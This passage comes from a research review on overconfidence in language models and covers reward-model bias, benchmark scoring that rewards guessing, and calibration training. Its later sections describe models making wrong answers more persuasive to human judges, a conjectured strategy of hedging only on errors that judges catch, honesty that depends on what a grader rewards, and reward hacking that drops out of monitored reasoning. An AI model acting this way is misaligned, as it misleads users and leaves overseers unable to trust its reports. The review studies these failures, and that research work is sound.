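where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. Anything that preferred answers tend to have in common can lower this loss, including length and tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), citing earlier work, states that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference.

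Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took RewardBench, a test set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response, and added a confidence score, such as "Confidence: 2", to the end of each response. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. An instruction before each prompt told the model to rate its confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of its response from 0 to 10.

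They compared the responses in four ways:

- with no confidence scores, as in the original test;
- with a low score on the preferred response and a high score on the rejected one;
- with the preferred response set against an identical copy, one with a high score and one with a low score;
- with the rejected response set against an identical copy in the same way.

When the responses had no confidence scores, the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B usually ranked the response people preferred above the one they rejected. So did Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a DPO-trained assistant whose probabilities can serve as a reward model. When two copies of a response differed only in their confidence score, both models consistently ranked the copy with the high score above the other, whether people had originally preferred or rejected that response. Both models ranked the rejected response first much more often when it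 had a high confidence score and the preferred response had a low one.

Leng and colleagues repeated the test on other reward models and found the same bias in all of them, though its strength varied. The bias was weaker but still present when they removed the instruction about rating confidence, so the instruction explains only part of it.

Data for training reward models rarely contains confidence scores, so the bias probably didn't come directly from people's ratings of them. The reward models may have learned to favour assertive wording and extended this to numbers. They may also have treated the score as a rating of the response, especially since the instruction mentions helpfulness. Either way, the test shows how a reward model reacts to a confidence score, which is only indirect evidence of what human raters prefer.

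A judge who can't check an answer also has a sensible reason to prefer higher stated confidence, because if that confidence is honest, it is evidence that the answer is right. But when developers train a model to win that judge's approval, the model can raise its stated confidence without improving the answer.

A stricter test would use answers that are known to be false. People may reject a response because it is less helpful or badly written, not because it is wrong. One rejected response in the experiment explains how to detail a car by washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing it. High confidence in that answer wouldn't be much of a mistake. The results show that the reward models don't adjust for the overall quality of a response, but it is less clear whether they would favour high confidence in an obvious falsehood.

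### Stated confidence before and after preference training

To see whether assistants pick up this bias, Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of publicly available models. One pair was an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and a version trained further with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. The other was Tulu 2 7B before and after DPO. On commonsense questions, the models stated a wider range of confidence scores before preference training than after it, when they mostly gave scores near the top. The pattern was similar on five other tests.

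They then ran PPO themselves on 20,480 prompts, starting from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In one version, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did, so the ordinary reward model scored stated confidence directly. The table averages results from six tests in which the models answered without showing their working. Average stated confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE.

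| | Accuracy | ECE | Estimated stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 51.5% | 0.426 | 94.1% | 0.55 |
| after PPO | 54.1% | 0.411 | 95.2% | 0.55 |
| after PPO with confidence requests | 53.8% | 0.459 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 55.2% | 0.396 | 94.7% | 0.55 |
| after PPO | 55.7% | 0.401 | 95.8% | 0.54 |
| after PPO with confidence requests | 55.4% | 0.411 | 96.5% | 0.54 |

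Leng and colleagues' results are mixed on whether ordinary PPO makes calibration worse, although they say it does. Llama's average calibration error (ECE) fell because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. Estimated confidence rose on all six tests for both models, though only by about one percentage point on average.

The increase is small partly because confidence was already near its maximum. Before any preference training, the instruction-tuned Llama got 12% of the GSM8K problems right when it had to answer immediately, but its estimated stated confidence was 98%. This round of PPO therefore did not cause the model's high confidence.

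The version with confidence requests is much better evidence that the reward matters. Llama's estimated confidence rose to nearly 100% and its AUROC fell almost to chance, so its scores went from carrying little information about whether its answers were right to carrying almost none. The small model predicts this result when a high confidence score gets more reward whether or not the answer is right.

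Mistral changed much less, possibly because its learning rate was a fifth of Llama's and its initial penalty for drifting from the original model was five times as large. A strong enough penalty can keep an assistant close to the original model even when the reward model is biased.

Preference training with DPO also raised stated confidence in every pair of models in the paper. Across the six tests, stated confidence rose from 95.0% to 98.4% in one Llama 3 8B pair and from 94.7% to 95.2% in a Mistral 7B pair. The training for these pairs didn't specifically include confidence requests.

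### Grading that never rewards "I don't know"

A model can also learn to guess without any human approval if its developers judge it by tests that, like the exam described earlier, give zero for both a blank and a wrong answer. In the small model, such a test catches every error ($d = 1$), deducts no points for errors ($k = 0$) and gives nothing for declining ($h = 0$). The condition for answering becomes $1 - p < 1$, so answering has a higher expected score than declining whenever there is any chance of being right, even though the test catches every error.

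Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair reply containing made-up details.

Their remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$, then answering has an expected score of

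$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$. At 75%, answering and declining are worth the same. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for this case as 2, which is a mistake.) Higher penalties demand more certainty. The prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) include a penalty of 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99%.

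*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, gives a case where scoring by accuracy favors the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini by answering almost every question, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors. When the instructions stated how the test would score errors, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

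The paper also tests whether ordinary scoring discourages a simple way to reduce errors. Four leading models from late 2025 answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table gives the share of all questions each model got right and wrong. The share wrong is calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

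| | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For Gemini, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but also a seventh of the right ones. Most people looking up facts would probably accept that trade, but it would lower the model's score by ten points on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy. The models' repeated answers helped identify their errors, but ordinary scoring gave developers a reason not to use them.

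Telling the models about the penalty made them decline more often, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 points, they should have answered only when they were more than 75% likely to be right. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores, so fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, and they would have scored higher by declining every question. The same was true at a penalty of 9 points, where the threshold is 90%.

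This overconfidence is about when to answer, not how sure the answer sounds. If a grader checks only for the right date, "probably 3 March" and "3 March" earn the same point. Right-or-wrong grading gives a model a reason to name a specific date, but no reason to leave out "probably" or to write "95% sure". Training on approval could provide that reason, because a rater reads the whole answer.

Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations don't directly cause false answers. They claim that developers use the scores to choose data, training methods and models, so practices that encourage guessing survive. This is plausible, but their experiment changes the instructions given to finished models rather than training one model under each grading scheme and comparing the results.

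Reinforcement learning on checkable answers applies the same scoring during training. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a reward for correctness alone gives every wrong attempt zero, whether or not they agree with one another. A model can therefore learn to repeat one wrong answer, which makes its semantic confidence in that answer look high.

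Their own results show little sign of this. After correctness-only training on HotpotQA, average ECE over four question sets went from 0.173 to 0.186 for a Llama model, from 0.259 to 0.258 for a Qwen model and from 0.201 to 0.206 for a Mistral model. The Qwen result is a weak test because training hardly improved that model's accuracy on HotpotQA. But Llama's accuracy there rose from 19% to 31%, and its AUROC went up slightly. These figures use agreement among sampled answers as the measure of confidence. In the earlier experiment with OLMo 2, also on HotpotQA, stated confidence stayed almost uniformly high after the same kind of training.

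### Objections to the approval explanation

Raters also punish the errors they catch, so approval can teach a model to be careful. This happens in the small model when raters catch most errors. At $d = 0.8$, the assistant sounds sure only when it is more than 81% confident, which gives users useful information. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce false claims about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters are likely to recognise many of these, so the result fits the small model, though it doesn't show that detection is the reason.

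The objection is weaker for the errors that matter most here. A rater may not notice that an answer is wrong if checking it means looking up an obscure birthday or working through a long proof. Giving raters more time, search tools or reference answers should raise $d$. If the small model is right, training on those ratings should then produce more hedging on doubtful answers, including ones that sounded convincing to less careful raters.

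Another objection is that overconfidence starts before approval-based training. People often write with more certainty than they should, and a model that imitates them will too. Instruction tuning can add to this if its example responses rarely express doubt. Leng and colleagues' figures support this objection, since the instruction-tuned models already stated about 94% to 95% confidence while getting roughly half their answers right.

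Approval-based training may still be partly responsible, because the example responses used in instruction tuning often come from an existing assistant, as Alpaca's came from an OpenAI model. If approval-based training made that assistant sound sure, instruction tuning on its responses could make other models sound sure too, even if they were never trained on a reward. Researchers comparing models before and after their own preference training would count this as an effect of instruction tuning.

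A third difficulty for the explanation is that assistants sometimes hedge or decline too much, though the small model allows for this. If developers tell raters to value caution, so that $h$ rises to 0.95, then at $d = 0.5$ and $k = 1$ a confident answer has the higher expected reward only when $p$ is above 0.95. If a hedged answer receives as much reward as a confident answer with no error caught, confidence never has the higher expected reward. OpenAI's published guidelines, as Kalai and colleagues describe them, rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't specify the sizes of these differences, which determine whether a model should guess.

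Approval can therefore push stated confidence up or down, which doesn't explain why it usually ends up too high. A model can also be both too cautious and overconfident, declining often but still choosing badly when to answer. In the SimpleQA experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about a third of the questions, far more than the other three models, yet about 45% of the answers it did give were wrong.

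### How much each cause explains

The best estimate of how much training on approval raises stated confidence comes from small models, and the effect is modest. Ordinary preference training raised stated confidence by about 0.5 to 3.5 points, from about 95%. When the training also included requests for confidence, it rose by 5.6 points in Llama 3 8B, out of a possible 5.9. This shows that a biased reward can cause overconfidence. Leng and colleagues also reduced the overconfidence by correcting the reward, which makes it less likely that it was just a side effect of the extra prompts.

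These figures may understate the effect in leading assistants. The experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, and one of them shows how much a lower learning rate and a stronger penalty can limit the change. They also don't measure how readily an assistant writes "I think" in ordinary conversation, where training on approval has more room to change how it speaks than when its stated confidence is already between 95% and 100%.

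It is less clear why confidence starts so high. The base versions of Qwen3 were already as confident as the chat versions, which suggests that some of this confidence doesn't require assistant training. But in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, post-training made stated percentages much worse. The two results came from different prompts and scoring methods, so they can't be combined into one estimate of what instruction tuning contributes.

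Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense name the conversational format as another cause. The 18-point difference between answers in the assistant's turn and the user's is much larger than the effect of ordinary PPO. But it was measured in a finished assistant, and approval-based training could be one reason the two turns differ.

There is good evidence that grading rewards guessing and that models guess too often, but no estimate of how much of the guessing is caused by grading. When the instructions for SimpleQA stated a one-point penalty for errors, the average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. At least part of the guessing therefore depends on what the model is told about the penalty for errors. Users rarely state one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) imitates this situation by deducting 4 points for each error without telling the products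 it tests, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. A product does well under that rule only if it declines at about the right level of doubt by default, which training on ordinary accuracy does not reward.

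## What the gap means for people who judge the answers

Someone who can't check an answer may still learn something from how sure it sounds. How much they learn depends on how often the model sounds equally sure when it is wrong. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{sure})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{sure})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{sure} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{sure} \mid \text{wrong})}.$$

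Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, so the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. If 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones sound confident, a confident tone multiplies those odds by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90). If the figures are 90% and 30%, a confident tone triples the odds. The table shows both cases for 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and assumes the judge accepts every answer that sounds confident and checks every hedged one.

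| Right answers that sound sure | Wrong answers that sound sure | Chance of being right if sure | Chance of being right if hedged | Answers checked | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% | 65 | 30 |
| 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% | 280 | 210 |

When tone has only two levels, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the first two columns, so it is 0.525 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Experiments with real readers give values between these two.

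### What people infer from the wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches its readers. They measured internal confidence as the probability of the answer's letter for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on MMLU, and as P(True) for GPT-4o mini on trivia. They chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

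The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. If every answer sounded either sure or unsure, an AUROC of 0.59 could mean that 90% of right answers and 72% of wrong ones sounded sure. At 70% accuracy, an answer that sounded sure would then have a 74% chance of being right. An AUROC of 0.75 could mean that 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones sounded sure, which would raise that chance to 84%.

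The method may have made the explanations more one-sided than usual. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave the model its own answer and asked for an explanation, which encourages the model to argue for that answer.

In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and varied the length of the explanation. Readers' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, against 0.57 with no explanation). The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

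Better warnings still didn't help people answer more questions correctly. On the MMLU questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time across these experiments. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. A warning doesn't supply the right answer, though it is useful to someone who can look the answer up or do without it.

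In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Some participants saw no AI answers. The rest saw answers from a search assistant that was right on half of the questions and hedged either none of its answers or half of them. The hedges were either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems…").

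| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Where the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Where the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised participants' overall accuracy significantly, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The result is surprising because Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so participants couldn't use a hedge to tell whether that answer was wrong. The hedges helped because the assistant was wrong so often that almost any extra caution improved accuracy.

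Random hedges would do harm if the assistant were more accurate. When the AI was wrong, participants in the group that saw impersonal hedges were 15 percentage points more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones, but when it was right they were 12 points less accurate. At those rates, the hedges stop helping once the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is around 70%. Both figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of a few questions, but they show why a good assistant needs to hedge where it is likely to be wrong.

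Participants did better with the assistant that used first-person hedges than with the one that didn't hedge, but they were less willing to use it (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). This suggests that, as raters, they would have favoured the version that misled them more often. Impersonal hedges did not lower willingness (3.36), and hedges that appeared mostly when the assistant was wrong might also have lowered it less.

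People often rely on answers that don't claim certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) recorded how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on answers with different opening phrases. People relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 96% after "I am certain it's", and 68% after either "I'm fairly sure it's" or the neutral "I would answer it's". All the figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

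Showing more detail about uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions people made with a model's help, compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations and for the whole output. Token-level marks made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. Relation-level marks led people to click fewer links and search the web less. People may take a display of uncertainty as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

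### Whether approval-based training makes errors more convincing

If people judge an answer partly by how it reads, training on their approval could make wrong answers more convincing without making more answers right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with people as the final judges. A Llama 2 7B model answered questions about long stories from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. A 7B DeepSeek model wrote programs for exercises from the APPS benchmark.

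The researchers trained both models with PPO. For the stories, they tried a general reward model, trained on the votes of users who compare chatbots on the site Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly write a few simple tests.

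Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

| | Change in approval | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
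| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result isn't due to the model missing different questions. The judges didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on stories from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

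Training mostly changed the content of the models' wrong answers rather than how confident they sounded. The invented evidence looked more plausible, and the arguments no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests.

Later work weakens the study considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the study's code cut each story from about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. According to GPT-4o, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received no story text. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time. Training under these conditions could teach the model to argue well but not to answer correctly.

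They then repeated the version with the general reward model, using full stories, the newer Llama 3.1 and written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it. They didn't repeat the human judgements, the task-specific version or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

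In the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in training software, and that a reward model without the story stands in for a rater with no time to read it. The second point is reasonable, because raters often can't check everything, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question shouldn't see the story either.

The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Training for approval can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive to people when the model has almost no way to be right and its judge can't tell that they are wrong. The study is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. At least for the stories, it also doesn't show a model hiding what it knows, since a model that never received the relevant passage was mostly guessing.

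### The argument for concern

The worry about approval goes beyond any one experiment. It has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. *Larger models have better information about their own errors.* This is partly shown. Larger assistants' token probabilities usually rank their answers better, but probes improve less with size and mostly detect how hard a question is.

2. *Their wording doesn't pass this information on.* This is shown for small models' stated percentages and only partly shown for larger ones, whose percentages carry some information and, in one small trivia test, a lot. There is little evidence on unprompted wording, which is what most judges see.

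3. *People rely on wording when they can't check.* This is shown. Readers' confidence rose and fell with hedges that the experimenters had chosen, and even with the length of an explanation.

4. *Approval therefore rewards errors that judges don't notice.* This is partly shown. It follows from simple assumptions about how raters score answers, and reward models do favour high confidence scores. But ordinary preference training raised small models' stated confidence only slightly, and the best-known experiment with human judges has the faults described above.

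5. *A model that can predict which errors judges will catch could learn to hedge only on those.* This is conjecture. None of the studies above compared a model's hedging on errors that people catch with its hedging on errors that they miss.

The last step matters because a model that hedges selectively would be worse for a judge than one that sounds sure of everything. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge can recognise only 100 of those errors. The model hedges on 90 of these 100, on 10 of the other 200 and on 35 right answers. The judge sees that the model hedged on 90% of the known errors and concludes that its tone is an excellent guide to which answers are wrong. Of the 865 answers that sound sure, the judge knows that 10 are wrong, about 1%, but 200 actually are, or 23%. If the model had sounded sure of everything, the judge would have had no reason to trust its tone.

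Even an honest model with no strategy could hedge more on errors that people catch easily, because its activations may also mark those errors most clearly. To tell whether the hedging is strategic, researchers would have to compare wrong answers that a probe rates as equally likely to be right but that people catch at different rates.

### Replies to the argument

Instead of relying on tone, judges can search, run code or ask another model to look for mistakes, and developers can train models on tasks that can be checked automatically. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on true correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong. Similarly, accuracy rose substantially in the re-run by Chandna and colleagues once both the model and the reward model had the story.

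This reply is strong for training, where developers decide what raters and reward models can see, but weaker for everyday use. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 93% of participants without AI answers searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw answers without hedges. Everyone could check, but having an answer already made people much less likely to do so. A similar problem arises when models help judge answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that using one model to grade another assumes that the grader's confidence is sound, and that researchers seldom test this. Automatic checks don't fix the tone either, as the HotpotQA experiment showed.

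Better accuracy may also matter more than better warnings. The model in the second row of the first table is right 70% of the time and hedges well. Suppose a second model is right 95% of the time but sounds sure of 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A judge who accepts every answer that sounds sure and checks the rest would accept 90 errors and check 280 answers out of 1,000 from the first model, compared with 45 errors and about 53 checks for the second. If the second model still sounded sure of 90% of its wrong answers, the judge would accept fewer errors from it than from the first at any accuracy above 90%.

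So a reader who had to choose would be right to prefer the more accurate model. This assumes that people ask both models the same questions and that each error does the same harm. If people give the better model harder work, or stop checking because it is usually right, its remaining errors could do more harm. A model can also be both accurate and good at hedging. If the 95% model hedged as well as the less accurate one, the judge would accept 15 errors instead of 45, but would have to make 130 checks.

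The most direct objection is that the internal signal may mostly fail to affect the model's wording, as the experiments on small models suggest, so there is no need to suppose a strategy. In that case, a model would hedge about as rarely on errors that people catch as on equally doubtful ones that they miss, and step 5 would be wrong for current models.

The objection answers the charge of concealment but is weaker against steps 3 and 4, because a judge who trusts a confident tone is misled whatever caused it, and a rater who rewards that tone preserves it. The failed connection between a model's internal signal and its stated confidence could also be a temporary protection, since the model can't use the signal to choose where to hedge. Once training connects the two, the model could report its confidence accurately or selectively, and which it learns would depend on the reward.

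### Training pressure and what a model discloses

Step 5 requires a model to adjust what it discloses to fit what it expects a judge to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models can do something similar. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed.

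Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Promises broken | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so the larger change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. It is encouraging that the model could keep its promise, but the result suggests that the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues also tested coding tasks unrelated to honesty, such as choosing between single and double quotation marks, and found that sensitivity to the grader tended to rise during the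 run.

This evidence supports only part of step 5 as it applies to approval and confidence. The researchers planted the beliefs about the grader, whereas a model in ordinary training would have to learn from its rewards which errors raters catch. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would get.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures for the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26%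 more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacks were about as frequent at the end as at the beginning, which makes the penalty the likely cause. It was a small run and not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the training clearly reduced mentions of a problem without reducing the problem itself. A rater who marks down visible doubt could similarly remove the doubt from an answer without correcting the error.

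Højmark and colleagues recorded which action a model took, and Google recorded whether the reasoning mentioned an action. Neither study measured confidence or compared stated probabilities with how often the answers were right. A model could hide a shortcut and still report accurately how likely its answer is to be correct, or it could disclose every shortcut and claim to be 95% sure of every answer.

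The method with two sets of documents could provide the missing test of concealment. One copy of a model would learn from its documents that graders reward firm answers, and the other would learn that they reward admitted doubt. If the first copy stated higher confidence than the second only in answers that a probe marks as doubtful and graders can't check, that would be the first direct evidence for step 5.

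## Training models to say how sure they are

Overconfidence could be a fixed limit of language models, or it could result from training rewards that don't depend on the confidence a model states. Researchers can test this by rewarding accurate statements of confidence and checking whether models learn to make them. Lin, Hilton and Evans began this work in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3 to state a confidence in each answer, with its average accuracy on similar questions as the target. Later experiments have made stated confidence much better calibrated, sometimes with only a few thousand training questions. Much of the overconfidence is therefore not fixed, at least in small models. Discrimination has usually improved less.

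### Why a scoring rule works

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a probability $q$. The model earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the squared error of $q$. The expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The stated confidence $q$ affects the expected reward only through the term $(q-p)^2$, which is zero when $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, and stating 95% earns about 0.24.

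If the model states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is $p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If its second choice is 30% likely to be right, the expected reward for that answer is at most 0.09.

The point for a right answer is essential. Without it, the best expected reward for an answer is $-p(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. When *Beyond Binary Rewards* tested a reward without this point, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both zero.

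The scoring rule also affects whether the model tries to answer correctly. The squared-error penalty never exceeds the 1 point for a right answer, but log loss has no upper limit. With log loss, an answer less than about 65% likely to be right has a negative expected reward, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores better. The researchers showed this with a game in which the model guessed the next draw from five options and could also give an invalid answer. With log loss, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time. With squared error, it guessed properly and was right 34.4% of the time. This failure didn't occur with log loss on HotpotQA, so the incentive doesn't always lead to it.

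As a side effect, the squared-error reward gives less weight to progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to an honest model's expected reward, compared with 0.05 if only correctness counts. In the experiments below, this did little visible harm to accuracy.

### Results with marked answers

*Beyond Binary Rewards* applied this reward to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, training one copy on HotpotQA and another on mathematics. The HotpotQA questions came with paragraphs to read. For two thirds of the training questions, the researchers removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. After each answer, the model analyzed what might be wrong with it and then stated its confidence. The table compares this method with training on correctness alone. The new tasks are question sets that the training didn't cover.

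| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before HotpotQA training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Before mathematics training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
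| Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Scoring confidence during training greatly reduced ECE and lowered accuracy on the trained tasks by less than one point. The reward reduced ECE more than the written analysis did. When the HotpotQA-trained model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, but asking the correctness-only model for an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. A model trained with half a point for "I don't know" and no confidence score still had an ECE of 0.31, probably because this reward only teaches a model when to decline, without teaching it to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%.

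Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used the same reward, written as $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one. Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and barely changed accuracy (34.5% to 35.8%). The share of wrong answers with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. The model did more than lower its average confidence, since its Brier score was 0.166, and stating 35.8% for every answer would have given 0.230. All the tests used factual questions, so they don't show whether the training would help with programming or long tasks.

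They also compared the model's activations at the point where it states its confidence, before and after training. The overall arrangement of the activations hardly changed at any layer, and the model's predictions changed mainly for the confidence digit. This fits the idea that the model already had information about its errors and training connected this information to the stated number. The evidence is indirect, because a measure of overall similarity can miss a small change that matters.

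Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, get a similar result without reinforcement learning. After the model answers, they read the probability $q_i$ it gives to each possible confidence $i$ from 0 to 100, and train it to minimise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its real chance of being right. The loss scores only the number, which comes after the answer, so it doesn't reward deliberately wrong answers.

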